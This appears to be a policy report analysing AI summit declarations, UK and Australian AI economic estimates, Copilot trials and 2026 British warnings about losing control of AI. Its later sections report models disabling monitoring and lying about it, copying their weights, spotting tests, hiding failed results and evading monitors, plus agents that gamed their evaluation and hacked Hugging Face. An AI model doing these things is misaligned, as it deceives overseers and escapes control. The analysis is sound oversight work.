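The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU as participants, including the United States and China. They agreed that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They said this harm could come from misuse or "unintended issues of control", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They cited no study of the benefits or the risks, but resolved to support an international network of research on the safety of frontier AI.

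The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced a leaders' declaration and a ministers' statement, both reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China signed neither text. The leaders of ten countries and the EU did not mention catastrophe in their declaration. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU wrote that a model could pose "severe risks" by helping people make chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They cited an interim scientific report on AI safety as evidence.

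Ministers in Seoul also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without countermeasures, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. At that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, leaders agreed on no thresholds and named no catastrophic harm. Their *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Council of the EU, 2025) concentrates on access to AI, jobs and energy use. It does not cite the scientific report, although the first full edition had come out the month before.

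India, China, the European Commission and more than 50 other countries signed the statement in Paris, but the United States and Britain did not, according to *AI Action Summit* (Krishnamurthy, 2025). The United States had warned that regulation could hold back innovation, the Oman Observer reports. Britain, by contrast, thought the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

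Both countries signed in New Delhi a year later. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsements when the text came out. The final list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, including China and Russia, as well as the EU and a United Nations fund for farming. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It contains no scientific evidence and does not use the words "risk", "safety" or "harm".

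The day before the declaration came out, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the American endorsement showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The United States may also have signed simply because the declaration contained no obligations.

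### Potential benefits and manageable risks

Despite these differences, governments described benefits and risks in much the same way at every summit.

| Text | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | AI "has the potential to transform and enhance human wellbeing, peace and prosperity" | Countries should consider an approach that "takes into account the risks" |
| Seoul, leaders | "maximize the benefits" | "address the broad range of risks" |
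| Seoul, ministers | "unlock the benefits of AI for all" | "while addressing its risks" |
| Paris | Harnessing the benefits of AI | "depends on advancing Trust and Safety" |
| New Delhi | "unprecedented potential to drive economic and social development" | Understanding "the potential security aspects remains important" |

The benefits are mostly potential, which makes claims about them almost impossible to refute, because AI can have the potential to increase prosperity even if it never does so. At Bletchley, governments also used the word "potential" for catastrophic harm, and gave no probability for either outcome. Ministers in Seoul went further, recognising "the transformative benefits of AI for the public sector" as if these already existed, again without citing evidence.

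The declarations describe risks as things for governments to address or take into account, but this wording does not specify what a government should do when a larger benefit comes with a larger risk. Suppose that releasing a model quickly would bring £100 million in benefits and £40 million in expected harm, while releasing it more carefully would bring £70 million in benefits and £5 million in expected harm. The careful release would have the larger net benefit, at £65 million compared with £60 million. But a government could choose either and say that it had maximised the benefits and taken the risks into account.

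None of the declarations asserts that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks. A government could sign any of them while believing that AI will probably do more harm than good, because it would only have to accept that AI could bring large benefits, that it has dangers or "security aspects", and that countries should cooperate.

Whether they presuppose it is a harder question. A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted, and negating the sentence usually doesn't remove it. "Britain has stopped wasting money on AI" and "Britain has not stopped wasting money on AI" both presuppose that Britain used to waste money on AI.

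At Bletchley, governments wrote that AI "should be designed, developed, deployed, and used, in a manner that is safe". This could mean that anyone who develops AI must do it safely or stop. It could also mean that people should develop AI, and do so safely, which assumes that a safe way exists. The rest of the text fits the second reading better. Governments affirmed "the need for the safe development of AI", and their plans for research, testing and cooperation did not include holding back a dangerous model. They therefore assumed that AI can be worth having if it is managed well. This claim is weaker than saying that AI's benefits outweigh its risks on its present course, but it still needs evidence that governments and companies will manage AI well enough.

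In New Delhi, governments took more for granted, writing that "AI's promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". Someone who denied this would be disputing only how to distribute the benefits, not whether they exist. The signatories also called security "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". They presented it as a way to get more out of AI, which left no harm to weigh against the benefits.

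In these texts, only the thresholds proposed in Seoul could have made a government's decision depend on the size of the danger. If a model had crossed one, its developer would have needed countermeasures, however large the benefits. At Bletchley, governments promised to act "as appropriate", without saying what finding would make action appropriate. The New Delhi text could have stayed the same even if its signatories had believed catastrophe was ten times as likely.

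### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report that ministers noted in Seoul began at Bletchley, where governments asked for a shared body of evidence. The British government commissioned it, and its AI Security Institute provides operational support, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs a writing team of more than 30 people. A panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations comments on drafts. China, India and the EU have nominees on the 2026 panel, but the United States does not. The writers have the final say on the content, so a government cannot veto a finding the way it can veto a sentence in a declaration.

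In the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that loss of control could happen only if AI systems had both the ability and the tendency to undermine human control, and if people deployed them somewhere that gave them the opportunity, such as a cloud computing platform where a system could copy itself.

The evidence on ability came mostly from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) to a new server. Models also became better at recognising tests, which could therefore miss dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not cause loss of control, partly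 because they lost track of long tasks. But this judgement relied on research published before December 2025, when agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. Agents now often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so the point about long tasks needs updating.

The report describes a disagreement over how likely loss of control is, without trying to settle it. Some experts think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others consider even human extinction plausible. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. They conclude that the risk has an "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

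The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had divided experts into three groups. Some considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw it as a risk of modest likelihood that deserved attention because of its severity. The 2026 summary keeps the first group and merges the other two into experts who think loss of control is likely enough to "merit attention". A minister who reads only the 2026 summary would not learn that some experts consider it likely.

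Neither summary gives a probability, which an official would need to calculate expected loss. If one official took "implausible" to mean one in a million and another took "plausible" to mean one in ten, their estimates of expected loss would differ by a factor of 100,000. Bengio and colleagues list the lack of uncertainty estimates among the gaps in the evidence. They also found it difficult to say how likely a model would have to be to undermine control before mandatory countermeasures were justified. Ministers had hoped to have proposals for such thresholds a year earlier.

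The report does test the governments' assumption that AI's risks would be managed adequately. It found that technical safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations, and that risk management would "likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents". It also described most risk management as voluntary. These findings mean that governments cannot take adequate management for granted, though they don't show that AI will do more harm than good, since most incidents are not catastrophes.

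The report also cannot show whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, because it covers the benefits only briefly. Its three chapters are about what AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. A short passage on benefits in the executive summary mentions uses in healthcare, research and education. Some productivity figures, with gains of 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces, appear in a section on risks to the labour market. The report makes no policy recommendations, and its 2026 edition narrows the focus to risks at the frontier of AI, leaving out subjects such as bias and privacy that the first edition covered.

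The signatories expected others, including the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to assess the wider effects. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) came out in July, five months after the New Delhi declaration. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the report informed the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to which all 193 member states were invited.

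### Whether New Delhi used the findings

Bengio and colleagues published the second edition of their report in early February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in a foreword that the summit would showcase the report. India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, warned in another foreword that "our global risk management frameworks are still immature". The host government therefore knew about the report and had publicly accepted one of its main findings.

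None of this reached the declaration. A revised draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final text almost word for word. The draft left the number of countries blank and listed the endorsers as "A", "B" and "C", so the negotiators had largely settled the text before they knew which governments would endorse it.

The scientists' findings could have gone into the New Delhi declaration's passage on security, where governments wrote that a deeper understanding of AI's "potential security aspects remains important". At Bletchley, they had written that a deeper understanding of its potential risks was "especially urgent". Governments expressed less urgency in New Delhi even though researchers had since learned a good deal about the dangers, including that models can behave differently when they detect a test. Singh et al., in *For People,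 Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, describe this as a shift from existential risk to "secure and trusted AI".

India had a reason to concentrate on access. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with more than half in some countries. For a country with few AI users and no frontier developers, missing out on the benefits may be the more immediate problem. But a catastrophe that crossed borders would also harm people who had never used AI, and the declaration could have included a paragraph on that risk without weakening its promises on access.

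The New Delhi declaration does not mention the International AI Safety Report. The omission is harder to explain for the ten countries and the EU that signed the leaders' texts in Seoul, all of which endorsed the declaration. They had said in an annex that the report and similar assessments would help to "guide and align" their policies where appropriate.

### The OECD's two lists

The OECD's paper on the future of AI lists ten benefits and ten risks, which shows that an official body can describe both sides in more detail without claiming to know which is larger. The lists came from expert opinion. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) describes a discussion of early results from a survey about possible benefits, risks and solutions.

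The OECD's summary of the paper, *AI's potential futures*, gives estimates of the economic benefits: AI might raise the world's GDP by 1–7% by 2033, or increase it tenfold over several decades if someone builds AGI, which the OECD calls speculative. It gives no comparable figure for any of the risks. It lists catastrophe under "misaligned objectives", meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. The example is a program that screens job applications and repeats past discrimination, and the next sentence ends with "possible catastrophic consequences".

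Counting ten benefits and ten risks does not show which outweigh the others, because a catastrophe could outweigh all ten benefits, and a tenfold increase in wealth could outweigh many ordinary harms. Some effects also appear on both lists. For example, AI might reduce inequality by raising farm yields in poor countries, or increase it because rich countries can adopt AI more easily.

The OECD names the harms, so it can also recommend specific measures against them. Its ten policy priorities include clearer liability, bans on some uses and cooperation to stop competition from encouraging unsafe practices. Only one of the ten, incentives for AI in fields such as healthcare and climate change, is mainly meant to increase the benefits. The governments at the New Delhi summit named almost no harms and recommended little beyond wider adoption, voluntary measures and training.

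### A bargain and its later uses

Diplomats can answer that a declaration is a bargain and should not be judged as an analysis. It is meant to use words that many governments can accept, so that they will go on to cooperate. The way governments approve these texts supports this description. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) shows that EU member states had approved the Paris statement by 6 February, four days before the summit opened. In New Delhi, Vaishnaw told reporters there was already "huge consensus" and that "we are just trying to maximize the number" of countries, according to Common Dreams. India delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures.

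Bargains between governments can also be useful. In the one at Bletchley, the United States and China endorsed the same warning, and it led to a scientific report whose writers could speak more freely than diplomats. Britain's later plan for a G20 agreement on AI would depend on the same sort of negotiation.

The need for agreement only partly explains why the warning of catastrophe disappeared. Of the 28 countries that accepted the warning at Bletchley, 26 also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Some of the newer signatories may have objected to repeating the warning, but the earlier ones could have published it separately, as ministers in Seoul did with their longer list of severe risks. It seems more likely that some governments had changed their priorities.

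The defence also works only if readers keep treating the text as a bargain, and they often don't. On the second day of the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called the declaration an agreement "recognising a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI". Six months later, the leaders in Seoul wrote that a UN resolution had "solidified the global understanding" that AI needs safeguards. A resolution shows that governments accepted its wording, which is weaker evidence of what they understand than the leaders' statement implies.

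The clearest example of a negotiated opinion being presented as fact comes from New Delhi. In the summit's declaration, the signatories wrote "we believe" that AI's promise is best realised when everyone shares the benefits. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) says the declaration "recognises" this, which implies that it is true. The Commission made this statement on 20 February, a day before the declaration was published.

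Other writers cite the declarations' warnings in the same way. Bengio and colleagues quote the Bletchley declaration's statement that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI" to explain their choice of subject. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, cites the sentence on catastrophic harm as a warning from the countries represented. Both uses are fair, because Bengio and colleagues go on to examine the evidence themselves and the Atlantic Council attributes the warning to those countries. The summit declarations neither state that AI's benefits outweigh its risks nor give evidence for it, so a government that cited one for that claim would have to supply both itself.

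## The growth and savings figures in British and Australian AI plans

National AI plans often include figures for the technology's benefits, which summit declarations lack. In January 2025 the British government said that AI could be worth up to £47 billion a year to the economy, and that digital technology could save public services £45 billion a year. Australia's Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on economic policy, estimated AI's contribution to the Australian economy at A$116 billion. Each figure describes what could happen if organisations adopt the technology widely and it works, with no deduction for any harm.

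### Up to £47 billion a year

The AI Opportunities Action Plan contains 50 recommendations by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, which ministers promised to carry out. In its press release, the UK government cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year "if AI is fully embraced". Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI-fuelled industrial strategy* reports that ministers valued those gains, if fully realised, at "up to" £47 billion a year on average over ten years.

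The 1.5 points appear to come from the IMF's April 2024 forecasts. The forecasts gave a range of 0.9% to 1.5% a year for Britain, according to Bloomberg's *IMF Expects UK Economy to Be Big Growth Winner From AI Boom* (2024). "Up to" therefore refers to both full adoption and the top of the IMF's range. The bottom of the range would give about £28 billion.

The government does not seem to have published how it got from 1.5 points to £47 billion. The sum is probably what one year of extra growth adds, since 1.5% of an economy of roughly £3 trillion is £45 billion. It looks modest only because it leaves out how these gains accumulate. After ten years the economy would be 16% larger than otherwise, which matches the IMF's upper figure for the eventual gain, and the extra output would be worth about £480 billion a year.

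Ministers also said in the press release that AI could leave working people with more money. Bloomberg reported that the IMF had forecast a wage rise of 2% for low-paid workers and 14% for high earners.

Officials have worded the conditions differently over time. An earlier description of the plan, preserved in the OECD's database entry *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, said the effect depended on adoption and could be gradual. In a written answer to Parliament in July 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Business* (2025), the Treasury minister Lord Livermore said Britain could gain the 1.5 points "if we embrace it fully and safely". The word "safely" makes the benefit conditional on avoiding serious harm. He did not estimate how likely Britain was to avoid it or what failure would cost, so the £47 billion figure would be the same even if catastrophe were ten times as likely.

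IMF economists have since produced lower estimates. In *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) cite gains of 0.1% to 0.5% a year in total factor productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital. In their own baseline, this productivity rises by 1.4% over ten years and output rises by about 8%, half the earlier upper figure. Most of the 8% comes from firms investing in computing and other capital, which has its own cost. The productivity gain alone would be worth about £42 billion a year after a decade. Even this baseline assumes that Britain has dealt with its problems in planning, energy costs and business finance.

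The same economists also estimated the effect of foreign AI becoming 25% more expensive for British firms to adopt, perhaps because of a trade dispute. The gain in output after five years would fall from 3.26% to 0.54%, a loss of about £82 billion a year. Economists can evidently include a risk in a growth model when they can describe how it would affect firms.

UK ministers have also begun to cite an OECD forecast that AI could raise productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, adding £55 billion to £140 billion to the economy by 2030. The government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* gives both ends of this range, which is more informative than an "up to" figure.

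### £45 billion from public services

The second British figure comes from the UK government's *State of digital government review*, published later in January 2025. The figure covers "unrealised savings and productivity benefits" from fully digitising public services, equal to 4–7% of public sector spending. Some of these gains would come from ordinary online forms and databases rather than AI. According to The Stack's *HMG sees £45 billion jackpot if it gets it right*, the consultancy Bain & Co. delivered the review, drawing on more than 500 leaders in 120 organisations.

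A minister later gave a breakdown of the savings. Civil Service World's *Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says* lists £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £10 billion from reducing fraud, a total of £50 billion. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* puts the fraud item at £6 billion, which brings the total to £46 billion, closer to the £45 billion target.

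Officials had analysed the civil service and scaled up the results to the wider public sector. That is a large step, because most public employees are not civil servants, and nurses and teachers do different work from ministry officials. Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told a parliamentary committee that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess".

Only part of the £45 billion would be money that the government could spend on something else. Officials call a benefit cashable if it lets a department spend less. When a tool saves a clerk half an hour a day, the department saves cash only if it eventually employs fewer clerks. Otherwise, the benefit is whatever else the clerk does with that time. The minister said that a "sizable proportion" would be cashable but gave no number. The minister also said that the savings would need "substantial, bespoke investment", which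 officials were still trying to estimate, so the £45 billion doesn't account for costs. Yet the UK government told the public that the £45 billion was more than enough to pay for every primary school for a year, which makes the savings sound like cash.

The Treasury was more cautious. When asked why the June 2025 Spending Review left out the £45 billion, Treasury chief secretary Darren Jones called the figure "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits", according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). In another answer that month, also on Parallel Parliament, he said the Treasury "has not made a central assessment of AI adoption costs and savings".

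A year later, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the government still had no detailed, measurable plan for its digital programme, according to Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026). The £45 billion also cannot simply be added to the £47 billion, because public services are part of the economy.

### Australia's A$116 billion

Australia's figure is easier to check because the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) shows every step of the calculation. It starts from the low estimate by Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist whose forecast also appears in the White House's collection, and changes two of his assumptions. "Multifactor productivity" in the table is another name for total factor productivity.

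| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could help with | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks for which organisations use it | 23% | 70% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain in multifactor productivity over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |
| Extra GDP | About A$26bn | A$116bn |

Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of how many computer vision tasks firms could profitably automate at 2022 prices. The Commission expected prices to fall and used 70%. This is the average of two assumed figures, 50% of tasks for the half of uses that would need custom-built systems and 90% for the half that would use ready-made products. This change affects the Commission's estimate more than any other. With Acemoglu's 23% and the Commission's remaining numbers, the estimate would be about A$38 billion. The Commission also assumed that organisations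 would adopt every profitable use within ten years, although firms often take longer to change how they work.

Both estimates assume that AI saves 21.5% of the labour on a task. Acemoglu assumed that it saves nothing else. The Commission thought that half of the uses would also save capital, because a faster programmer needs less time with a laptop and a desk. Labour accounts for 53% of Australian output, so the average gain is

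½ × 53% × 21.5% + ½ × 21.5% = 16.4%

Finally, the Commission divided 2.3% by 0.53 to account for the extra investment that more productive firms make, which gave a 4.3% rise in labour productivity. In an economy of A$2.67 trillion, that is worth A$116 billion a year by the end of the decade. Without the extra investment, the gain would be about A$61 billion. The British headline implies a gain of 16% over the same length of time, nearly four times as much. The gap comes more from the choice of forecast than from differences between the two countries.

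The Commission called its figure "back of the envelope" and stressed the uncertainty. The price of AI helps determine which uses are profitable, but the Commission did not subtract that price from the gain. Its calculation also does not include harm.

The Commission first published the A$116 billion figure in August 2025, while the government was considering a dedicated AI law, and warned that new rules could stifle AI, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. In its final report in December, the Commission recommended AI-specific rules only as a last resort, including the mandatory guardrails the government had earlier proposed for high-risk settings. It welcomed the government's new National AI Plan for relying on existing laws.

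The estimate does not support that choice, because it concerns the value of AI, not the effect of rules on AI. The Commission acknowledged that it could not directly estimate the effects of AI policy reforms. If guardrails reduced the share of suitable tasks for which organisations use AI from 70% to 65%, Australia would lose about A$8 billion a year by the Commission's method. The guardrails would be worth having if they prevented more harm than that. They might not, but A$8 billion is much easier to outweigh than A$116 billion.

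### What the Copilot trials measured

Governments have also tested AI with their own staff. From October to December 2024, 20,000 British government employees in 12 organisations used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. They saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025).

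Staff estimated their own time savings by choosing a range, from less than five minutes to more than an hour, and analysts averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. The survey was answered by 7,115 people, or 36% of those with licences. They were probably keener on Copilot than the rest, since only 2% of them had never used it, whereas around 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If the people who didn't answer saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 licence holders was about nine minutes.

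The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, examined the savings more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Its analysts gave about 70% of 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. They asked everyone to keep a diary for a week and received 300 usable ones, which recorded how long each task took and how long it would have taken without Copilot. The analysts then counted the time as lost if staff had discarded the result or had done the task only because they had Copilot. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6. Drafting a document still saved 1.3 hours, while scheduling took 0.6 hours longer.

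Multiplying these averages by the number of times staff recorded each task gives about two hours per person per week, or 25 minutes a day. The close match with the larger survey suggests that staff estimated consistently, but they could all have overestimated. The department therefore also watched six people do short tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. Assessors who did not know who had used Copilot scored the results for accuracy out of five.

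| Task | Time with Copilot (min:sec) | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot users did much better at summaries but much worse at slides, which they finished quickly. In data analysis they were slower and less accurate, although the diaries showed time savings. Eleven people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results show why saving time on a task is not always a benefit.

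The department found no robust evidence that the saved time made staff more productive, and colleagues without Copilot noticed no improvement. Some users spent the time on more strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. Measuring productivity "was not a key aim" and analysts collected little data on it, so they may have missed a gain.

### From saved minutes to finished work

The Magenta Book, the Treasury's guide to evaluation, asks departments to consider what would have happened without a policy, ideally by using a comparison group. The business department had given some Copilot licences to randomly chosen staff, and could have compared their output with that of other randomly chosen staff who had none. Any difference beyond chance would then have been due to Copilot rather than to the enthusiasm of volunteers. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's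 Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) went further, supplementing the answers of 1,716 users with a second survey for comparison and a statistical analysis. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency relied on participants' own estimates in its Copilot trial and acknowledged that these could be too high or too low.

Auditors also need to know whether a saving happened and how much of it remained after costs. Suppose an official costs £50,000 a year and works seven and a half hours a day. Saving 26 minutes a day frees time worth about £2,900. If the licence, training and checking cost £500, the department gains as long as the official puts at least 17% of that time to good use. If the true saving is nine minutes, the official has to put half of it to good use. The tool could easily be worth buying in either case, but a department that reported the full £2,900 would be overstating its saving.

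Gains can also shrink between one stage of a job and the next. In a 2026 study of software development, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Before a release, people also have to decide what to build, review the code and test it. If coding takes up a share s of the work and AI makes it g times as fast, total output rises to

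1 / (1 − s + s/g)

times its former level. The two percentages would fit a process in which coding was 36% of the work and became 2.8 times as fast. The Australian method partly allows for this by counting only the tasks that AI affects. It would still overstate the gain if the extra code, drafts and slides waited for reviewers or turned out not to be worth having.

### Forecasts based on older AI

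The forecasts may also be too low. The British trials tested the late-2024 version of Copilot, and most of the evidence for the 21.5% saving comes from models that were already old when the Productivity Commission cited the evidence. The Commission acknowledged this and pointed to research in which newer models improved complex legal work and earlier ones did not. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected.

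The Commission's adoption figure is based partly on computing costs falling by 22% a year, whereas Bellon and colleagues cite a fall of roughly 90% a year in the cost of using AI models. They add that estimates of AI's potential could be too low because AI may speed up innovation. If AI could help with 40% of tasks instead of 20%, and saved twice as much labour on each, the Australian estimate would quadruple to more than A$460 billion a year.

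Officials who raise their forecasts for this reason should also reassess the harms. An AI agent that can do a day's programming without help can also do more of the work of a fraud or a cyberattack, and people have less chance to notice its mistakes. If a government updates only its estimate of the benefits, the balance will seem to improve even when the dangers have grown faster.

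## The British government's warnings about loss of control in 2026

In autumn 2026 British ministers kept promising growth from AI, but they also began to warn that people might lose control of it. Officials had mentioned human extinction in the 2023 impact assessment, but it did not affect their choice of policy. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, made loss of control his main argument for international rules. He announced several measures but did not estimate how likely loss of control was.

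### From "doomerism" to a tipping point

In July, AI agents from OpenAI escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask what assessment the government had made of the incident and whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In a letter to another committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) called the safety of the British people the government's "overriding priority" and said it was keeping all possible interventions under consideration.

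A week later he warned against too much fear. Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reports that he wanted the government to find a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". That middle ground is hard to locate without probabilities. If a pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and an optimist at one in a million, the ordinary average is about one in 20. The geometric average, which treats each tenfold difference as an equal step, is about one in 3,000. These two midpoints could justify very different policies.

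On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents act beyond their instructions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He said officials were planning how to respond to such incidents and considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could protect against "loss of control risks", for example by having organisations report near misses. He gave no probability for such incidents. In a speech the same day, he called public safety a "non-negotiable priority" and praised AI's "extraordinary potential" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

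The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks on 29 November. The next day he told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees, that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He meant that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. On 2 December, Lynch (2026) reported that Narayan, the AI minister, had suggested he was worried about the risk of human extinction.

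Narayan's remarks in October and December are compatible, since a minister can fear extinction and still think his colleagues neglect AI's benefits. But the government's emphasis changed within two months, and Burnham cited the Institute's letter as his reason.

### What the Institute told the prime minister

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), argued that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, which speeds up progress and leaves less time to assess risks. They also argued that people are becoming less able to monitor the systems that do this work. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes their conclusion that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

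The table shows some of their evidence, as reported in Faisal and ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's most capable public model.

| Subject | Finding | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Work by AI agents at OpenAI | Almost six eight-hour days for each day a researcher works, up from half a day early in 2026 | OpenAI |
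| Research and development led by AI at Anthropic | 26% in August, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic |
| Speed at which models improve | About twice as fast as before | METR, using internal company data |
| Awareness of tests | GPT-6.2 Astra suspected a test in 85% of runs | AI Security Institute |
| Checking another model's behaviour | GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could read the other model's reasoning | AI Security Institute |

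The companies' own figures are the weakest evidence. OpenAI's figure measures how much its agents work rather than how much they achieve, although the company also reported that they complete almost half of several-hour research tasks without human help. Anthropic based its 26% on ratings by its own models. Both companies sell AI agents, so they benefit from making them look productive. METR has no such interest, and its estimate also points to faster progress.

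The Institute's tests bear more directly on control. GPT-6.2 Astra usually suspected it was being tested, even though the testers had tried to disguise the tests. According to Faisal, it also hid failed results from reviewers. When a model was used to check other models, it missed more than twice as many violations if it could read their reasoning, which developers had hoped would make violations easier to spot. This is worrying because companies already rely on AI to monitor AI.

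People can't simply take over the checking. ai-monitor reports that Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at once on its internal platform, and that its automated monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts, of which people read about 50, or one in 2,000. The other flags may mostly be false alarms, but nobody can confirm this without reading a good sample of them.

The July incident shows that such failures can also happen outside tests. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another spent five days coordinating to manipulate their own evaluation, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. The incident is evidence that a leading developer can fail to notice for days that its agents are out of control, but not that an AI system could escape human control permanently, since people regained it.

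De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as saying that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The techniques may still work, but a developer who builds such a system cannot yet show that it will be safe, and the dispute is partly about who should have to prove what.

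The passages quoted in the press give no probability of losing control, no date and no estimate of the damage. In them the government says it is "highly uncertain", which doesn't mean it thinks the danger is small. An official who believes the chance is somewhere between 1% and 50% is also highly uncertain, and would have good reason to act at either end of that range. The phrase "potentially significant consequences" could likewise describe anything from a week without hospital computers to extinction.

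Burnham read the letter's conclusion to the committee, including its uncertainty. His own phrase, a "dangerous tipping point", was firmer than the letter's wording, and Narayan's worry about extinction went beyond the harm described in the quoted passages. Both may be justified, but the quoted passages support Burnham's phrase better than Narayan's worry, because their evidence is about oversight weakening, not what would happen if it failed.

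### What the government did next

Burnham called for international agreement on four "guardrails", set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
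- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it

He wants the G20 to adopt them in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December 2026. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous Spending Review.

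Much of this concerns cyberattacks. Burnham spoke days after an attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. He said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. He ordered a review of every department's cyber defences and promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Such defences would also help against AI agents that break into computers on their own, as OpenAI's did in July, but they would not stop a company from training a model it can't control.

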